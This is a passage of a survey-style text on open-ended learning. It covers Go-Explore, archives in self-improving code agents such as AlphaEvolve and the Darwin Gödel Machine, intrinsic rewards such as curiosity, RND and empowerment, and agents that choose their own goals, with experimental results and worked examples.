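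Ecoffet and colleagues focused on eleven games that were hard to explore or that earlier algorithms played worse than people, and Go-Explore beat the average human score in all of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, it scored 43,791, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm and 4,753 for the average person. In Pitfall, it scored 6,954, while earlier algorithms had scored nothing under the same rules. A good description of places made a large difference, as it did in novelty search. When the researchers defined places by hand, using the room, the agent's position and (in Montezuma's Revenge) the level and the keys it held, Go-Explore's scores in the two games rose to about 1.7 million and 102,571.

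In another test, a simulated robot arm earned a reward only when it put an object on the correct shelf. Neither PPO nor an agent with an added curiosity bonus for reaching rarely visited places earned that reward in a billion frames of training. Go-Explore's exploration found ways to reach all four shelves in about a fiftieth as many frames, and the policies it then trained succeeded in 99% of trials. The task's reward was equally sparse for all three, so the first two failed because of how they explored, not because there was nothing better to achieve.

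Loading saved games gives Go-Explore an advantage that a robot in the real world wouldn't have. A version that used the hand-defined places but traveled back to them with a learned policy still averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall.

High scores don't always mean new abilities. When Ecoffet and colleagues removed the time limit from Montezuma's Revenge, one agent often scored more than 40 million. They consider the game solved at the end of the third level, so most of those points probably came from repeating what the agent could already do.

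### Archives of programs that improve programs

Several recent systems apply these ideas to computer code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes one of them, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which keeps a population of programs that each attempt to solve a problem. A language model alters some of the better programs, and an automatic evaluator scores the results. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) reports that when researchers tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, it often matched the best known result and sometimes improved on it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve preserves variety by using either MAP-Elites or separate "island" populations. The features that define the MAP-Elites cells can be as simple as a program's length.

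*CodeEvolve* (2025) tested whether such an archive helps a similar open-source system. One version used MAP-Elites, and another kept a population of limited size and added a new program only if it scored higher than the worst member. The system surpassed AlphaEvolve's results only with MAP-Elites.

Other studies suggest that the archive matters less. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that simple and complex methods did about equally well at improving mathematical bounds when they searched the same space of programs, and that widening the space helped all of them. One of its simple methods asks the model to solve the problem from scratch many times, and another shows the model randomly chosen earlier programs that ran successfully. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), however, argues that these methods don't consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and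 a related system, ShinkaEvolve, in any area, but it proposes another simple method that competes with both systems.

These results count against elaborate archives, but they don't support always building on the highest scorer, because neither of the two simple methods does that. A strong language model may produce enough variety by itself to reduce the need for an archive. The same paper also found that when the task was to design the instructions and tools around a language model, noisy evaluations led every automated search to choose designs that did worse than a simple majority vote among the model's answers.

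*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of pure score-following. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and the code that directs it. At each iteration, the system picks an agent from its archive, and that agent studies its test results, proposes an improvement and rewrites its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code. The system favors agents with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any agent. The table shows the share of tasks solved after 80 iterations on two sets of programming problems.

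| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Keeps the archive, but the starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Always building on the best agent gave about two thirds of the full system's gain on both tests, so following the score helped substantially. Building on the latest agent did much worse for a different reason. That version continued from the latest agent even after a bad change and could not return to an earlier one.

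The full system's best agent on SWE-bench descended from two versions that had scored lower than their parents. A search that always built on the best agent would have passed over both. This fits the idea of stepping stones, but the evidence is limited. The Polyglot scores in the table come from only 50 tasks, so the 8-point gap between the full system and the one that followed the score amounts to four tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, which makes it less likely that the gap was luck.

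If an agent's own score poorly predicts what its descendants will achieve, a search could try to estimate their success directly. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by a measure of whole clades (an ancestor and all its descendants). This resembles moving from reward to value in reinforcement learning, because the search evaluates an agent by what that agent leads to.

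*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also rewrite the procedure that produces improvements. In one test, which is a case of deception, the agents had to write a reward function that would train a four-legged robot to raise its body as high as possible. Standing tall is a local optimum, meaning that small changes to it lower the score, even though jumping gets the robot higher. A reward that simply measured height scored 0.348. The new system's agents had practised only on rewards for walking, but they almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, with a median score of 0.372.

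Without an archive, the median fell to 0.116. On a second task, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, it fell from 0.71 to zero, although the uncertainty was large. The version without an archive always built on its latest agent, so these results show the benefit of being able to return to earlier agents but don't measure the harm from following the score.

An archive helps a search reach higher scores, but it doesn't add to the objective. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its extension use a fixed score on a fixed set of tasks, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that they have not shown unbounded improvement. Once an agent solved every task, the score could not reward further improvement, however varied the archive. For this reason, Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest changing the tasks along with the agents, much as POET does with its terrains.

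## Rewards based on the agent's own learning

Designers can keep agents learning by changing the tasks as the agents improve, or by using a reward that falls as an agent learns, so that it has to move on to something else to keep getting rewarded. The second is a kind of intrinsic reward, which depends on the agent's own experience or learning rather than on an outside task. Designers usually add an intrinsic reward to the task's reward, although some experiments use it alone. Novelty search applies a similar idea to populations of robots, while an intrinsic reward guides a single agent from one step to the next.

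### Visit counts

The simplest intrinsic reward depends on how often the agent has been in its current state. If n(s) is the number of visits to state s, a common choice is

i(s) = 1/√n(s)

The agent earns 1 point for its first visit to a state, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth, so it heads for the states it has visited least. In a world with 100 states, an agent that has spread 10,000 steps evenly among them earns only about 0.1 per step. This low bonus does little harm because the agent has already visited every state many times.

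Counting fails when the agent rarely sees the same thing twice. No two images from a robot's camera are identical, so every count is 1 and staring at a wall earns as much reward as exploring. Pseudo-counts avoid this by using a model of how common similar observations have been, so a slightly different view of the same wall counts as familiar.

### Prediction error

An agent can also detect novelty by trying to predict what will happen next. It then gets a reward equal to its error:

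r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ turns an observation x into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and f is the agent's prediction of the next list from its current observation and action a. If the agent predicts (2, 5) and the features are (3, 3), the reward is 1² + 2² = 5. Errors are usually large where the agent has little experience, and they shrink as it learns.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents received neither the game's score nor a signal that a game had ended. In 75% of the Atari games, agents using one way of choosing the features scored higher than an agent acting at random. In Breakout, for example, hitting more bricks leaves a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the familiar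 full wall, so the agent learned to stay alive.

In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the game's emulator stopped working properly.

These results depend partly on the games. Designers tend to show new scenes to players who are doing well, so novelty and score often rise together. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey they did not, and a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

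Rewarding prediction error can also help an agent reach an external goal. In a nine-room maze with a single reward at the far end, an agent given only that reward never reached it. An agent that also received a bonus for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time.

### The noisy television

Prediction error is a misleading reward when the error can't shrink. The standard example is a television showing static. Suppose a robot can watch the static or play with a simple toy or a harder one. Its error is always 1 for the static. For the simple toy, the error starts at 0.8 and falls by a tenth with each try, and for the harder toy, it starts at 0.9 and falls by a fiftieth.

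If the reward is the size of the error, the robot gets more reward from static than from either toy, so it watches static forever and learns nothing. If the reward is the fall in error, the robot gets 0 from static, 0.08 from a first try with the simple toy and 0.018 from a first try with the harder toy. A robot that can estimate these rewards starts with the simple toy. After 15 tries, the reward for the next one would be only 0.016, so the robot switches to the harder toy.

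A thousand tries with the static would earn 1,000 points under the first reward, but the simple toy can earn at most 0.8 points in total under the second, because the successive drops in error add up to the first error minus the last.

Burda and colleagues put a television in their maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Agents learned drastically more slowly, although some eventually reached the goal consistently. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), visit counts reliably prevent agents from getting stuck on such noise in small grid worlds, where counting is feasible. Features that represent only what the agent can control help against some kinds of noise, but they fail when the agent's own actions trigger it.

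### Learning progress

A learning progress reward is based on how much an agent's error falls or its competence rises. Jürgen Schmidhuber's early curious agents, from 1990, received rewards for prediction errors. In 1991 he switched to rewarding improvements in prediction, because noise and the predictor's limits could keep errors high permanently.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, restates the idea in terms of compression. Let B be how compactly a learner can describe some data D, so that B rises as the description gets shorter. The data's interestingness I is the rate at which B improves:

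I(D) ∝ ∂B(D)/∂t

The agent's reward is the number of bits it saves by finding a better description of its past. Suppose it has stored 1,000 binary digits and then notices that they repeat the same ten digits. It now needs only those ten and a short instruction to repeat them, so it earns a one-time reward of nearly 990 points. The agent earns nothing from a dark room, whose description is already as short as possible, or from static, which has no shorter description.

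What counts as noise also depends on the learner. A short program can produce the digits of π, but a learner that looks only for statistical patterns will never predict them better than chance. A reward for learning progress would lead this learner to abandon π, although a better learner could predict the digits. An agent may therefore give up on something valuable because it can't yet make progress on it.

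Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, made learning progress work on a physical robot. Measuring it is harder than it sounds. Suppose a robot's error is 0.8 at gripping objects and 0.2 at following a moving light. If it stops gripping and starts following, its error drops by 0.6 without its having learned anything, so it could earn rewards by switching at the right moments. Their system therefore divides the robot's situations into regions and compares errors only within a region:

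learning progress = average error a little earlier in this region − average error now

Averaging prevents one lucky prediction from being mistaken for progress. The system starts with a single region and splits it as the robot gains experience, so nobody has to tell the robot which activities are different.

In a simulation, a wheeled robot tried to predict its distance from a toy. Some sounds made the toy move at random, some made it jump to the robot, and others made it stop, so that the distance depended on how the robot moved its wheels. The robot largely avoided the sounds that made the toy move at random. It first concentrated on making the toy jump, which was easy to predict, and then on making it stop, which was harder. It learned to predict the harder case about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random.

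The researchers then put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. In a typical run, the dog first looked around, then bit and hit at random, and later learned to bite the first toy and hit the second. In all 200 simulated runs, it reached a period of repeated successful biting, and in 78% it reached one of successful hitting. Nobody had rewarded either skill or fixed the order. But the designers had programmed the biting and hitting movements and provided only a few toys, so the dog had little left to learn.

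Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a related quantity, expected prediction error, for choosing goals.

### Random network distillation

Measuring improvement takes a lot of computing, which makes it hard to use in large experiments. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a cheaper way to avoid many noisy televisions. They give one neural network, the target, random weights and never train it. They train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the target's output for each observation x. The reward is the predictor's error:

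i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Here f̂ is the predictor and f the target. The target's outputs mean nothing, but the predictor learns to match them on familiar screens and still gets unfamiliar ones wrong. An agent that predicts the next observation will always make errors about a coin toss. A random network distillation (RND) agent avoids this problem because it only has to match the target's output for the picture of heads or tails after the coin lands, and it soon learns to do this for both.

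The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer collects keys and opens doors to get through 24 rooms on the first level. The RND bonus, added to the game's own score, raised the average result to 8,152 points. PPO without a bonus scored 2,497, well below the average person. An agent given a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation scored only 400, because it ran into a form of the noisy-television problem. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict which room it would be in next, and it went back and forth between two rooms to collect the bonus.

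An RND agent that never received the score still found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21. But RND did badly at choices with distant consequences. The level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door once, and the last room lies behind two doors. To reach that room, the agent has to save two keys instead of using them sooner for an immediate reward, and it rarely saved them.

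The form of the bonus may matter less than these scores suggest. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compared several bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge with the same learning algorithm, each tuned on that game. Pseudo-counts matched the newer methods and reached 5,000 points within 200 million frames. All the methods beat their originally published scores, mostly because the learning algorithm was stronger. The comparison left out some techniques that had helped the original RND agent, so it doesn't show that the complete systems are equally good. Go-Explore later scored far higher than any of these methods.

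Static can still trap an agent that uses RND, because every frame is new to the predictor. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent carried a television through a maze and could watch it at any time, and the television produced the highest RND rewards. The paper proposed rewarding a surprise only to the extent that it was a new kind of surprise. This reduced the television's attraction but did not remove it, and the agent did only moderately better than one with no intrinsic reward.

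In 2025, Runpeng Dai and colleagues tried similar bonuses on language models trained on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. They added one bonus for responses to which the model assigned a low probability and another when several estimates of a response's value disagreed. Scores on AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose by about 3 points compared with the same training without the bonuses. The gain shows that the models explored possible solutions better, but it is not evidence of open-ended development, because the training still ultimately rewarded correct answers.

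### Empowerment

The rewards described so far favour things the agent doesn't yet know. Empowerment favours control. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations:

E(s) = the highest possible I(A; S′), among all ways of choosing actions A in state s

Here S′ is what the agent observes afterwards, and I is mutual information, as in the bit-equivalent. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, describes this quantity as how much the agent can reliably and perceptibly influence the world.

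When the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different possible outcomes. Suppose a robot can stand still or try to move in four directions. In the middle of a room it has five possible outcomes, or 2.3 bits. In a corner it has three, or 1.6 bits, and in a locked box it has one, or 0 bits. A robot rewarded for empowerment therefore moves away from walls and keeps out of boxes.

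A remote control that changes channels at random adds nothing to empowerment, because the picture doesn't depend on which button the robot presses. But a working remote with eight channels gives 3 bits, more than the robot has in the middle of the room, so it may stay on the sofa with the remote. Empowerment also doesn't fall as a state becomes familiar, so once the robot knows which reachable state gives it the most control, it has no reason to leave unless a new skill or tool would give it more.

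### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

It may seem odd to reward an agent for anything other than what its designer wants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, explain why this can help by separating the reward from the measure of success, which they call fitness. A fitness function F scores an agent's whole lifetime h, and the optimal reward function is

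r* = the r for which the average of F(h) is highest

where h is the lifetime of a particular agent learning from r, and the average covers all the environments it might face.

In one experiment, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for each step it wasn't hungry. Drinking added nothing, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 when it was merely hungry, so it penalised thirst even though thirst didn't directly lower fitness. When the reward made avoiding thirst too valuable, the agent ate too little.

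A reward for drinking, present from birth, saves time for a slow learner with a finite life. A perfect learner would not need this reward, because its value function would reflect that drinking makes eating possible.

In the other experiment, food came in boxes, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps, which was half of the agent's life. The best reward made opening boxes attractive from the start. The agent spent that first half opening empty boxes, which looked like play, and was ready when food appeared.

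Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, directly tested how the benefit of an internal reward depends on an agent's limits. A simulated bird searched three corridors for a worm, and each time it ate one, another appeared elsewhere. The bird sometimes had to plan eight moves ahead to foresee a meal. A bird that could plan ahead, but by fewer than eight moves, did better with an added bonus for actions it hadn't taken recently in its current position. The bonus didn't help a bird that couldn't plan at all, or one that could plan eight moves ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent never benefits from a reward that differs from the designer's.

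When the bird couldn't see the worm from a distance or remember where it had looked, it found about one worm every 116,000 steps if rewarded only for eating. A bird moving at random found one every 167 steps. With the best combination of rewards, the bird found one every 13 steps, compared with about 9 for an agent that could remember its search. Because the worms kept moving, the bird did best when it never stopped exploring.

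Curiosity is not always the best reward. In another version, the bird couldn't distinguish two positions inside a dark room, so it could never predict its movements there, and a reward for high prediction error would have drawn it into the room. The best reward penalized prediction error heavily and gave a small bonus for rarely tried actions. With this reward, the bird learned to go round the room, and it ate every 11 steps instead of every 72.

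### Rewards that are themselves learned

Singh and colleagues found their best rewards by trying thousands of candidates, which would be impractical in a larger world. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) calls the earlier results weak mitigation because they showed that better rewards exist but ignored the computation needed to find them.

In 2020, Zeyu Zheng and colleagues developed reward functions by gradual adjustment instead of trial and error. Their reward function is a neural network, and each new agent learns from it over a whole lifetime. They adjusted the network over many lifetimes to improve the agents' total score on the real task. It came to reward useful exploration first and then the use of what the agent had found. The learned rewards also worked for other kinds of agent and when the environment's dynamics changed, although each new agent still had to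 learn its own policy from scratch.

Meier and Mujika (2022), in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, change the reward during a single agent's development, without any outside score. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy until it reaches the states that the current reward network favours.
2. Run that policy and record the states it visits, then act at random for a while and record the states just beyond.
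3. Retrain the reward network to give low values to everything that this and earlier policies visited and high values to the new states, and start again.

They tested this in a maze where an agent acting at random would need about 7 × 10²⁷ attempts to reach the far corner. Their agent got there after roughly 40 rounds, each of which produced a new skill. Each new policy reused what the last one had learned and often began by following it for a while. When the researchers removed any one of three ways of reusing earlier learning, training got stuck after 19 to 29 skills on average.

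Simulated robots trained with the same method learned to do flips and to run on one leg. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent collected the first key and reached several rooms. This was far less than RND achieved, but each skill remained available as a separate policy.

### Exploration and lasting growth

Keeping skills matters because an agent earns intrinsic reward for finding something out and then stops earning it. The RND agent trained without the game's score sometimes scored many points while handling new objects, but had no reason to repeat those actions once they were familiar. Curious agents do retain some of what they learn. Burda and colleagues found that an agent trained by curiosity on the first level of Super Mario Bros. explored the second level faster than one starting from scratch. The advantage was weaker on the third level, where the colours changed from day to night.

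Rewarding learning progress can sustain growth only while the agent keeps encountering things it can learn. The total reward from an activity can't exceed the agent's initial error on it, so a fixed set of activities provides a limited total reward. The reward directs the agent towards what it can learn next, but the environment has to provide new things to learn, and the agent's network has to remain able to learn them. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes curiosity over long time scales as perhaps the field's most important and most difficult challenge. Most experiments so far cover one game or a few toys.

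An agent rewarded for learning progress could keep learning forever without learning anything useful. A robot might spend its life learning the patterns of floor tiles in one building after another. The agent gets no lasting reward from static, which has no pattern to learn, but each tile pattern is new and learnable. A knowledge-seeking agent, built only to gain information, could have the same problem. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, but acknowledges that curiosity might be harmful. It can certainly lead an agent into danger, as when the RND agent had collected the points it knew how to get and then often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such risky moments remained rare in its experience.

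A task reward can limit this by making useful discoveries worth more than useless ones. The optimal reward framework goes further by keeping an intrinsic reward only if agents that learn from it score higher on the designer's measure of fitness. That gives a reason to prefer worms to floor tiles, but it also brings back the limits of a fixed objective. Once the bird catches worms as fast as the grid allows, no change to its reward can improve its fitness.

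## Agents that set their own goals

After mastering the worm hunt, the simulated bird could keep learning if it took up a new task, such as cracking nuts. To do so without a designer's help, it would have to choose its own goal and judge whether it had reached that goal.

Goal-conditioned agents, which take a goal as an extra input, have part of what an agent needs to set its own goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a pair (z, R), where z is a compact description of the goal, such as a position, a picture or a sentence, and R is a reward function that measures progress towards it. If the description is "find something red", R might give the agent a point for finding a red ball.

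In the standard version of the problem, engineers choose the goals and write the reward functions. Colas and colleagues use the word autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate their own goals and reward functions. Sigaud and colleagues argue that such agents are useful when nobody can anticipate the tasks an agent will face, because nobody can then write the reward functions in advance.

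Self-set goals can also build more lasting skills than a curiosity bonus does, because the agent can practise until it reaches a goal reliably and then keep the goal and the policy together as a reusable skill.

### Choosing goals by expected prediction error

An agent that can pursue many goals needs a rule for choosing among them. Gershman calls such a rule a subjective function, because it depends on the agent's own state and not just on an outside task, and gives five criteria for a good one:

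- Coverage: the agent should pursue a wide range of goals and not cycle among a few.
- Efficiency: it should prefer goals it can achieve now, and move on promptly once it has achieved them.
- Compatibility: the rule should reuse calculations the agent already makes while pursuing a goal.
- Resistance to self-deception: the agent shouldn't be able to do well by declaring every state rewarding.
- Robustness: the rule shouldn't depend on awkward design choices, such as whether hunger counts as part of the state.

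An agent that always chooses the goal with the highest value would repeat the nearest achievable goal forever and never try the others. Gershman proposes choosing goals by expected prediction error, which measures how much better a goal will turn out than the agent expects.

Suppose the agent has picked a goal state that gives a reward of 1, while every other state gives 0. Its value function assigns an estimate V̂(s) to each state s. The prediction error at time t compares that estimate with the reward the agent gets and its estimate for the next state:

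δₜ = R(sₜ) + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

The expected prediction error U is the average discounted sum of these errors:

U(s₀) = average of [δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

The reward terms average to the goal's true value, V(s₀). The estimates cancel in pairs, +γV̂(s₁) against −γV̂(s₁) and so on, just as the potentials did in reward shaping, and only −V̂(s₀) remains. Therefore

U(s₀) = V(s₀) − V̂(s₀)

This requires bounded estimates that stay fixed, or nearly so, while the errors add up.

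For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot is two steps from its goal, where the task ends. The goal's true value from there is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Suppose the robot's estimates are 0.1 now, 0.5 after one step and 1 at the goal. Its errors are 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35 on the first step, 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 on the second, and 0 at the goal. The discounted total is 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.71, which is the true value minus the robot's first estimate, 0.81 − 0.1.

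Once the robot has picked a goal, subtracting its starting estimate doesn't change which route is best. The subtraction matters when the robot compares goals, because each goal has its own estimate. For example, the robot might compare opening a door, which it has mastered, with stacking two blocks, which it would manage more often than it expects, and trying to walk through a wall.

| Goal | True value V | Estimate V̂ | V − V̂ | V − 0.8V̂ | V − 0.8V̂ once it has learned to stack |
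|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Stack the blocks | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Walk through the wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot chooses by value alone, it opens the door forever. If it chooses by expected prediction error, it stacks blocks. But once its estimate for stacking is correct, all three goals score 0 and it has no reason to prefer any of them. Gershman therefore also considers a version that gives some weight α to value:

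αV + (1 − α)(V − V̂) = V − (1 − α)V̂

With α = 0.2, the robot still starts with the blocks. It returns to the door as soon as its estimate for stacking passes 0.4, so the weight on value ends the learning slightly early.

Gershman argues that the rule meets the criteria. Goals that are too easy or too hard give no positive surprise, and many agents already compute prediction errors in order to learn. An agent couldn't game the rule by declaring every state rewarding, because it would come to expect the reward, but it might by keeping its estimates too low. A robot that had mastered the door but kept its estimate at 0.5 would score 0.4 for opening it every time. Gershman expects an agent to earn less value if it inflates its errors by learning slowly, but this robot would still open the door just as well.

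A more basic difficulty is that the robot doesn't know V. If it did, it could correct its estimate and the difference would vanish. It therefore has to predict which goals it has misjudged without knowing exactly how its estimates are wrong. If V means the value under its present policy, the robot also can't tell a skill it hasn't begun to learn from an impossible one, since both have a value and an estimate of 0.

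Goals that the robot overrates are a problem too. If it expects 0.7 from catching a ball and the true value is 0.4, catching scores −0.3, which is worse than walking through the wall. Gershman sees avoiding disappointing states as an advantage, and connects it to evidence that people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. For a learning agent it is also a drawback, because the agent misses the experience that would correct its overconfidence.

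Gershman acknowledges that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm and leaves open how well it would work with a vast number of goals. The evidence for it comes mainly from psychology. In one experiment, researchers asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall, and most took one within easy reach. When the researchers suggested making a game of it, the children tended to choose pencils they had to jump for. This result fits the idea that people choose goals whose outcomes can teach them something, but other theories of play could also explain it.

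*MAGELLAN* (2025) describes a related method, in which an agent built on a language model predicts its learning progress on each goal, including goals it has never seen. The agent mastered every goal in a test environment called Little-Zoo, where earlier methods failed unless experts supplied extensive knowledge. It learned for itself which goals belong together, and did about as well as a version that used groups defined by experts. Gershman's rule would need a similar way to judge an untried goal by its resemblance to familiar ones.

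### When the goals run out

An agent that has mastered every goal in Little-Zoo can make no more progress there. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) similarly describes an autotelic agent's curriculum as a progression from easy goals to harder ones until the agent has mastered every skill it can.

Gershman expects the new rule to produce open-ended learning, because the agent keeps looking for goals it can't yet reach. But each goal in the main version of the framework is a state of the environment, so a world with finitely many states has finitely many goals. Once the agent's estimates are all correct, every goal has an expected prediction error of zero. An agent that gives some weight to value then repeats the most valuable goal, as the robot does with the door. For learning to remain open-ended, something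 else has to keep adding goals.

### Values that change as the agent develops

New goals could come from changes in what the agent values. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent by three components that develop together. C is its cognitive architecture, which selects values and skills and makes plans. U is its set of skills. V is its set of value functions, which here represent needs and preferences, such as health, wealth or peace, rather than estimates of future reward.

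Suppose a hungry agent is in a kitchen. Its architecture selects food as the value that matters now, along with skills such as recognising objects and moving around. The agent builds a graph of the objects and their relations, imagines a future graph that includes a meal, and acts to turn the present scene into the imagined one. If the meal turns out badly, the agent uses that feedback to improve its cooking.

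New values lead an agent to learn new skills. An agent that has met its own needs may start to care about its reputation, and to protect its reputation it must learn to predict what other people intend. If it later comes to value the welfare of a community, it needs more advanced social skills.

He and colleagues call the question of where this development ends the stopping problem, by analogy with the halting problem in computer science, which asks whether a given program will ever finish. They don't prove that their question is undecidable, as the halting problem is. They use a monkey to illustrate three ways in which development could stop:

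- The monkey reaches the limit of its skills. It can't learn to fly, however useful that would be.
- It sees no value in learning more once it can feed itself and survive.
- Its cognitive architecture can't find any higher value or new action to pursue.

These limits are harder to separate than the list suggests. He and colleagues say that monkeys could strike stones together and eventually make fire, but don't because they can't recognise the value of doing so. Yet a monkey that already liked being warm might want fire if it knew what striking stones could do. It may need knowledge of cause and effect rather than a new value.

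He and colleagues also consider a mathematical model in which C, U and V together move down the slope of some function F. F can then never rise, so it must level off if it has a lower limit. They point out that the agent need not settle. For example, let x be an agent's skill and let F(x) = e⁻ˣ. If x starts at zero and moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope, then x = ln(1 + t) and F = 1/(1 + t) after time t. F approaches zero while skill keeps growing, though ever more slowly. But He and colleagues don't derive F from a working agent, so a designer can't use the model to predict whether a particular agent will stop.

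### Whether a fixed set of values must run out

Hegelich and colleagues reply that the framework draws its values from a predefined set, so the agent must eventually exhaust them. Activating a value already in the set, or giving it more weight, does not add a new one.

An agent can't keep forming new purposes indefinitely by combining old ones either. Suppose it has three basic purposes, each of which makes certain signals from the world relevant. Any signal is relevant to some, all or none of the three, so there are at most 2³ = 8 kinds of signal. Hegelich and colleagues require each new purpose to take in signals that no earlier purpose covered, so an agent that forms purposes only by combining the original three can adopt at most eight in succession. With ten basic purposes, the limit is 1,024.

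This argument applies more clearly to He and colleagues' equations than to their description. In the equations, a selector picks from a given set of values, and no rule generates new ones. But He and colleagues also describe an agent whose values can expand through its own experience or through demonstrations, as when children imitate their parents. If a demonstration can introduce a value that wasn't in the set, the limit doesn't apply. They don't specify how the agent would form such a value, though, so Hegelich and colleagues are right that a mechanism is missing.

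An agent can keep learning even if its list of values can't grow. For example, the agent in the insatiable logistic bandit has a single fixed purpose and always has more to learn.

Hegelich and colleagues would give the agent a standing instruction to create new purposes whenever its existing ones saturate. The agent would draw these purposes from questions that its current rules can't settle. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with computable rules and enough arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The agent could adopt a new rule that settles one of these statements, but the enlarged system would contain other unsettled statements, so the agent would never run out of questions.

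Hegelich and colleagues also prove a theorem that limits their own proposal. They measure the information in an agent's history by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. If the agent starts from a fixed state, follows fixed computable rules and receives nothing from outside, a program can reproduce its first n stages from that state, those rules and the number n. The history then contains at most a constant plus about 2 log₂ n bits. If each stage had to add 1 bit that nothing earlier could account for, a million stages would require a million bits, but the theorem allows only about 40 beyond the constant. They accept that the same limit applies to a finite group of such agents, and conclude that the new information has to come from outside.

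An agent could still gain abilities without gaining information in this sense. A fixed program could keep proving new theorems from the same axioms, and people might learn a great deal from the proofs, but the program's history would contain very little information by this measure. Hegelich and colleagues accept that a fixed program can generate endless complexity, but they don't count listing every possibility as intelligence, because a program that does this rejects nothing. Most theorems interest no one, so a program that proved only worthwhile ones would need a way to recognise them.

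### Using a language model to judge what is interesting

An agent with an unlimited supply of goals has to ignore most of them, and learning progress alone isn't enough to identify the useless ones. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that attempts to define interestingness by a formula have repeatedly gone wrong. They instead use a language model to identify the interesting goals, because its training text includes a great deal of what people have written about what interests or bores them.

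The OMNI paper tested its method in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The test included 15 tasks counted as interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe, 90 counted as boring, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. In one version, the agent trained mostly on tasks where its success rate was changing. The OMNI version also used a language model to label tasks as interesting or boring, based on what the agent could already do, and made the boring ones a thousand times less likely to come up. Both versions gave the same reward for completing a task.

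The researchers repeated the comparison in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 kinds of task, and in a simulated kitchen with an unlimited number of possible tasks. In the kitchen, the language model GPT-4 invented tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The table shows the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time in the first two environments, or more than 60% of the time in the kitchen.

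| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| By learning progress and a language model's judgment | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

In Crafter, the OMNI agent also learned more of the boring tasks, although it rarely practised them. Practising varied skills apparently prepared it for the repetitive ones better than direct practice did.

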